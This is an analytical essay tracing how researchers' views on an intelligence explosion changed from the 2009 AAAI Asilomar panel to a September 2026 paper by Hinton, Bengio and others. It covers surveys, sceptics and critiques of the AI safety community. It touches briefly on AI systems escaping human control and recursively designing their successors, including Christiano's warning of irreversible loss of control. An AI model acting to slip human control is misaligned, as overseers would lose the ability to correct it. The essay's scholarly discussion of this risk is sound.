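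In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of how AI might affect society in the long run. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members. They included the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the machine learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won a desert race with a robot car. Kurzweil, Bostrom and the other prominent advocates were not on the panel.

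After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the panel's members met for a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering DNA. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI was making "relatively graceful" progress that AI researchers found somewhat disappointing.

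One of the panel's three subgroups reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion, a "coming singularity", and large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning people's attention to nearer problems.

The interim report recommends "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", but it does not explain this verdict or identify which step of Good's argument the members rejected. The closest it comes to a reason is the remark about disappointing progress. Slow progress was good evidence that nothing dramatic would happen by 2015, but weak evidence about 2040, since progress in 2009 might have looked just as slow either way.

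Some members also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its different forms, partly so that people could judge how likely each one was. This request is somewhat at odds with assuring the public that the likelihood was low. A person can reasonably judge a vague prediction improbable on every reading, but only after considering those readings, and the members who asked for better definitions apparently thought nobody had done this properly.

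The panel still gave the idea some serious attention. It called for research on checking how complex systems behave, and another subgroup warned that criminals and hostile governments might use AI in malicious software. Early press coverage of the study was not reassuring. The coverage AAAI lists includes a July 2009 New York Times article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

### Philosophers take it up

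Chalmers's 2010 article changed the discussion among philosophers, though it offered no new technical evidence. He and the guest editor Uziel Awret planned a symposium after a consciousness conference in Tucson. They eventually received 26 commentaries, enough to fill two issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

Because Chalmers had numbered his premises, Awret could sort many of the objections by the premise they attacked. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain is the kind of machine engineers could simulate. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, suspected that gains in intelligence would bring diminishing returns in the ability to design more intelligence. The physicist Frank Tipler argued instead that the laws of nature make the Singularity inevitable. He reasoned that only an intelligence explosion could deal with the entropy of a collapsing universe, but most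 cosmologists don't expect the universe to collapse.

Many of the commentators were more interested in consciousness and personal identity than in the argument for an explosion. Dennett set the Singularity aside and argued with Chalmers about consciousness. Several others discussed whether a person copied onto a computer would be conscious, or would be the same person. This is unsurprising in a consciousness journal, but the 26 replies gave the argument for an explosion much less scrutiny than one would expect from so many.

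*Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), which Eden edited with three colleagues, went further in presenting opposing views together, printing many chapters with a short reply by someone who disagreed. Modis, for example, argued that the Singularity cannot happen, and Kurzweil replied. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, became a bestseller.

The article and the two books made the subject much safer for academics to discuss, but that doesn't mean it became more probable. Chalmers was already famous for his work on consciousness, so he risked little by going first. A graduate student who had read Good in 1995 and had the same thoughts would have risked more by discussing them.

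### What changed in five years

In 2015 Selman explained, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, why opinion among AI researchers had changed in the five years or so since the panel met. He recalled that the panel had generally felt AI deserved careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside the field, and the researchers had found them alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". By 2015, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently.

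His main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear, after researchers had worked on the problem for more than fifty years. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods assuming that another system would supply a description of the world, but none did. Selman said that even Thrun's winning car had driven around "blind". Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to what they had already built.

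He also pointed to deep learning, which relied on ideas from the mid-1980s that had needed far more data and computing power to work. Few had predicted its success, and many researchers had given up on neural networks. Finally, companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing in the field on an unprecedented scale.

These are good reasons to change one's mind about how soon machines might match people, since the panel had relied on the pace of progress and that pace had changed. They are much weaker reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, because being able to recognise cats does not help a machine design its successor. Selman claimed only that more researchers saw human-level AI and beyond as approaching, and added that they had no consensus on what to do about it.

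He was careful about what remained unknown. One of his examples was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam", which a machine can interpret only if it knows that Styrofoam is weak. Language models now handle sentences like this easily, so a sceptic who relied on that obstacle in 2015 should be less sceptical now.

### New names for an old idea

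Opinion may have changed partly because people were being asked to believe something different. The Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013. Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence* that he avoided the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had come to suggest a technological utopia. By the mid-2020s, researchers were writing about "AI R&D automation" and about an intelligence explosion that comes from better software alone, as in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

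The new terms helped the subject reach places where the old term would have looked odd. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes Good and compares two views of what AI companies are now doing. Some observers see the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to the spreadsheets that replaced paper. Economists have modelled the loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

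Nobody can measure how close we are to a cosmic destiny, but a company can measure what share of its research is done by machines. The narrower claim also leaves out the year 2045, immortality and the merging of people with machines. A scientist who laughed at Kurzweil in 2005 can therefore accept it without taking anything back, so some apparent converts may not have changed their minds.

In 2026 the word "Singularity" came back into use, mainly among people who run AI companies. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports a speech in which Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, used the quoted phrase. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the Singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Vinge meant the end of the human era, but under the newer definition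 a company could say the Singularity had arrived as soon as its software made its researchers slightly faster.

### What researchers say when asked

The research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences how likely it is that the argument is "broadly correct". In the survey's version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster.

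In 2016, when 21% of the researchers who received the survey responded, the answers were:

| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the respondents gave the argument at least an even chance, seven years after the panel had reported overall scepticism. AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022, when 17% responded, and in 2023, when 15% did. Each time a little more than half gave the argument at least an even chance, so the share barely changed.

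Researchers were still changing their minds about timing. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and their combined estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers apparently took ChatGPT as evidence that powerful AI would come sooner, but it hardly changed their views about what would happen after that.

The low response rates are a reason not to take the majority too literally. Suppose that only 40% of all researchers gave the argument an even chance or better, but that 20% of them answered the survey, compared with 12% of the others. Then the overall response rate would be about 15%, and the share of favourable answers would be

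(0.4 × 0.20) / (0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.12) = 0.080 / 0.152 ≈ 53%.

A minority of the field could therefore look like a small majority. The flat trend is more reliable than the level if the same sorts of people kept answering.

The question is also imprecise. Someone could think the argument broadly correct and still doubt that AI will ever do nearly all research, since the argument only describes what would follow if it did. The question also covers technology in general, which could change more slowly than AI itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) instead interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people who worked at the leading AI companies.

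### The September 2026 paper

Twenty-two people published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on 28 September 2026. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning; the chief scientist of OpenAI; a co-founder of Anthropic; and Horvitz. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their central claim is that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible through software alone. They estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI system working on research problems produced about 500,000 tokens in what would be a working day for a person. If AI systems reached expert level and cost no more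 to run than today's, one company could therefore have the equivalent of

10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20 million researchers.

The authors allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

The authors have substantial reservations, and put some of the most important in the notes. Their central estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are above 1 in all three fields studied, but in two of them the range of uncertainty extends well below 1. Training a leading system can take three months or more, and the authors have no direct evidence on how much such delays would matter. They add that even machines generally superior to people might not speed up technology very much, because experiments and supply chains take time. In one note they concede that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky and remains an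 area for future work", though members of the 2009 panel had asked for that work seventeen years earlier.

The paper calls on governments to make AI companies report how much of their research is automated, to develop ways of slowing that research down, and to prepare society for the consequences. It warns that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

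Only two of the sceptical panel's 25 members, Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, signed the 2026 paper. Selman did not. Two signatures don't establish that the whole panel has changed its mind. People decline to sign papers for many reasons, so the missing names are very weak evidence of what the other members think.

Even Horvitz and McIlraith need not have changed their estimates much. The panel said an explosion was unlikely, and the paper says one is possible and the stakes justify serious attention. Someone who gives an explosion a 10% chance could sign both. The documents differ more clearly on what to tell the public. In 2009 the experts wanted to explain why people should feel comfortable, and in 2026 they wanted governments to act urgently. A person can make that shift by deciding that the subject is worth studying, without coming to believe that an explosion will happen.

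The paper's references reflect the change of vocabulary. They include Good's article but nothing by Vinge, Kurzweil or Chalmers. They do include a book by Drexler, which the paper cites when it lists atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies an intelligence explosion might bring.

### Where the sceptics stand now

The day before the paper came out, Ramez Naam published a sceptical essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process and that each gain in capability should add less speed than the last. He also argues that further progress needs exponentially more money and computing power, and that nobody can yet see progress speeding up.

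Naam told Popular Science around 2014 that AI was not moving towards general ability at all. He is still a sceptic, but his later objections are to much stronger claims, about how far and how fast the automation of research can go.

The disagreement about acceleration sharpened in November. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal records and guessed that AI caused about 80% of a recent speed-up in the company's progress. Noahpinion points out that the report relies on data outsiders cannot see and on the company's own measure of capability. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a less dramatic conclusion from their own model, in which ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

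The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sympathetic to the sceptical view that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and social change more gradual than enthusiasts expect. But he knows of no conclusive argument for this view, and he thinks the best sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. He also thinks sceptics should stop confidently predicting that deep learning is about to "hit a wall", a phrase the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used in the title of a 2022 article. Marcus was right that language models would go on making strange mistakes, but deep learning did not stall nearly as soon as his title suggested.

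Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not co-write the September paper. He has long argued that language models are the wrong route to real intelligence, but he doesn't deny that machines will surpass us. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* describes a paper in which he and his colleagues propose a new goal for the field, a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do. If he is right about language models, the companies now building them could fail to produce an intelligence explosion, and someone else could still succeed.

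Skeptics still ridicule the Singularity, but believers now ridicule skeptics too. Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* responds to the psychologist's arguments against superintelligence. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that this is all the theory he needs, which does not answer the point about observation. He also says he would enjoy reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence. This is modus tonens, the tactic of repeating an opponent's claims in an incredulous tone instead of refuting them.

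### Why opinion moved

New evidence explains part of the shift well. Selman named specific results that he and his colleagues had not expected, and the dates researchers forecast in surveys changed after ChatGPT. If campaigning or money had been the main cause, support for the argument for an intelligence explosion would presumably have grown too, but it hardly changed. The last of these surveys was in 2023, before AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them, so the surveys don't show what has changed researchers' views since.

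Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. He had worried about AI for years, so he was not a converted sceptic, but he had publicly expected a milder outcome.

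Critics give more weight to money and organisation. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors, describes a community that grew out of the study of human extinction and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members meet on the same web forums, take advice from the same career services, enter the same prize competitions and publish forecasts that other members use. Some then move into companies, universities and government. The paper argues that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge reinforce each other, so outsiders should understand the culture before they judge the claims.

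If they are right, the number of people who agree is a poor guide to how many have checked. The September paper gives this worry some support. Three of its main sources, on diminishing returns, computing power and how close the gains are to the threshold, share an author, Parker Whitfill. Two of the paper's own authors also helped write the economists' working paper, its source on hard-to-automate tasks. An error in a shared assumption could therefore affect several parts of the case. But the September paper also reports a result from Whitfill's work on computing power that would rule out a software explosion under some conditions. A community that only wanted to confirm its beliefs would probably have left that result out.

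The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a harsher charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, belief in the Singularity, and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that hopes of utopia and fears of extinction both serve to justify building general-purpose AI, while its makers neglect the people it already harms.

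This may explain why rich donors paid for the research, but we can't judge from an idea's origins whether machines can speed up their own improvement. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering objection that doesn't depend on that history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose, and nobody can do that for a system that is supposed to do everything. This is a serious point about safety, but it is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that worries about an intelligence explosion are a distraction. If machines that nobody can properly test were also designing their successors, there would be more reason to worry about such an explosion.

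Advocacy has made agreement more visible. The Decoder's *the ai pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* describes a public statement whose signatories include Hinton and Bengio. Both are also named on the September paper, so they should not be counted twice. In *AI #189*, an October 2026 newsletter that sides with the campaigners, thezvi described the wave of public warnings as a "preference cascade", in which people speak up one after another, as Anna's colleagues did. If so, many people had been worried for some time, and the sudden increase in warnings does not imply equally sudden new evidence.

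Commercial motives are hard to rule out. At least five of the 22 authors hold posts at AI companies, counting Dawn Song of Berkeley, whom Stan also describes as a Meta vice president. Warning that a company's product may soon transform the world also advertises the product. But the authors ask for compulsory reporting and outside auditors, which would be expensive for their employers. A large company may sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but the authors would apply the strictest rules mainly to the companies with the most advanced systems.

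The gap that Field and colleagues found between academics and company researchers has several possible explanations. People at the companies may believe in explosive growth because they profit from it, because they have seen systems that academics have not, or because believers are more likely to apply for the job. One way to separate these explanations is to look at people who leave. If pay were the main cause, their belief should fade once they stop receiving it. Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that Hinton has been among the loudest voices about the dangers of AI since leaving Google. This is only weak evidence against the financial explanation, because we hear mostly from people who left in order to speak. Someone who quit because he found the idea silly would have had less reason to talk to the press.
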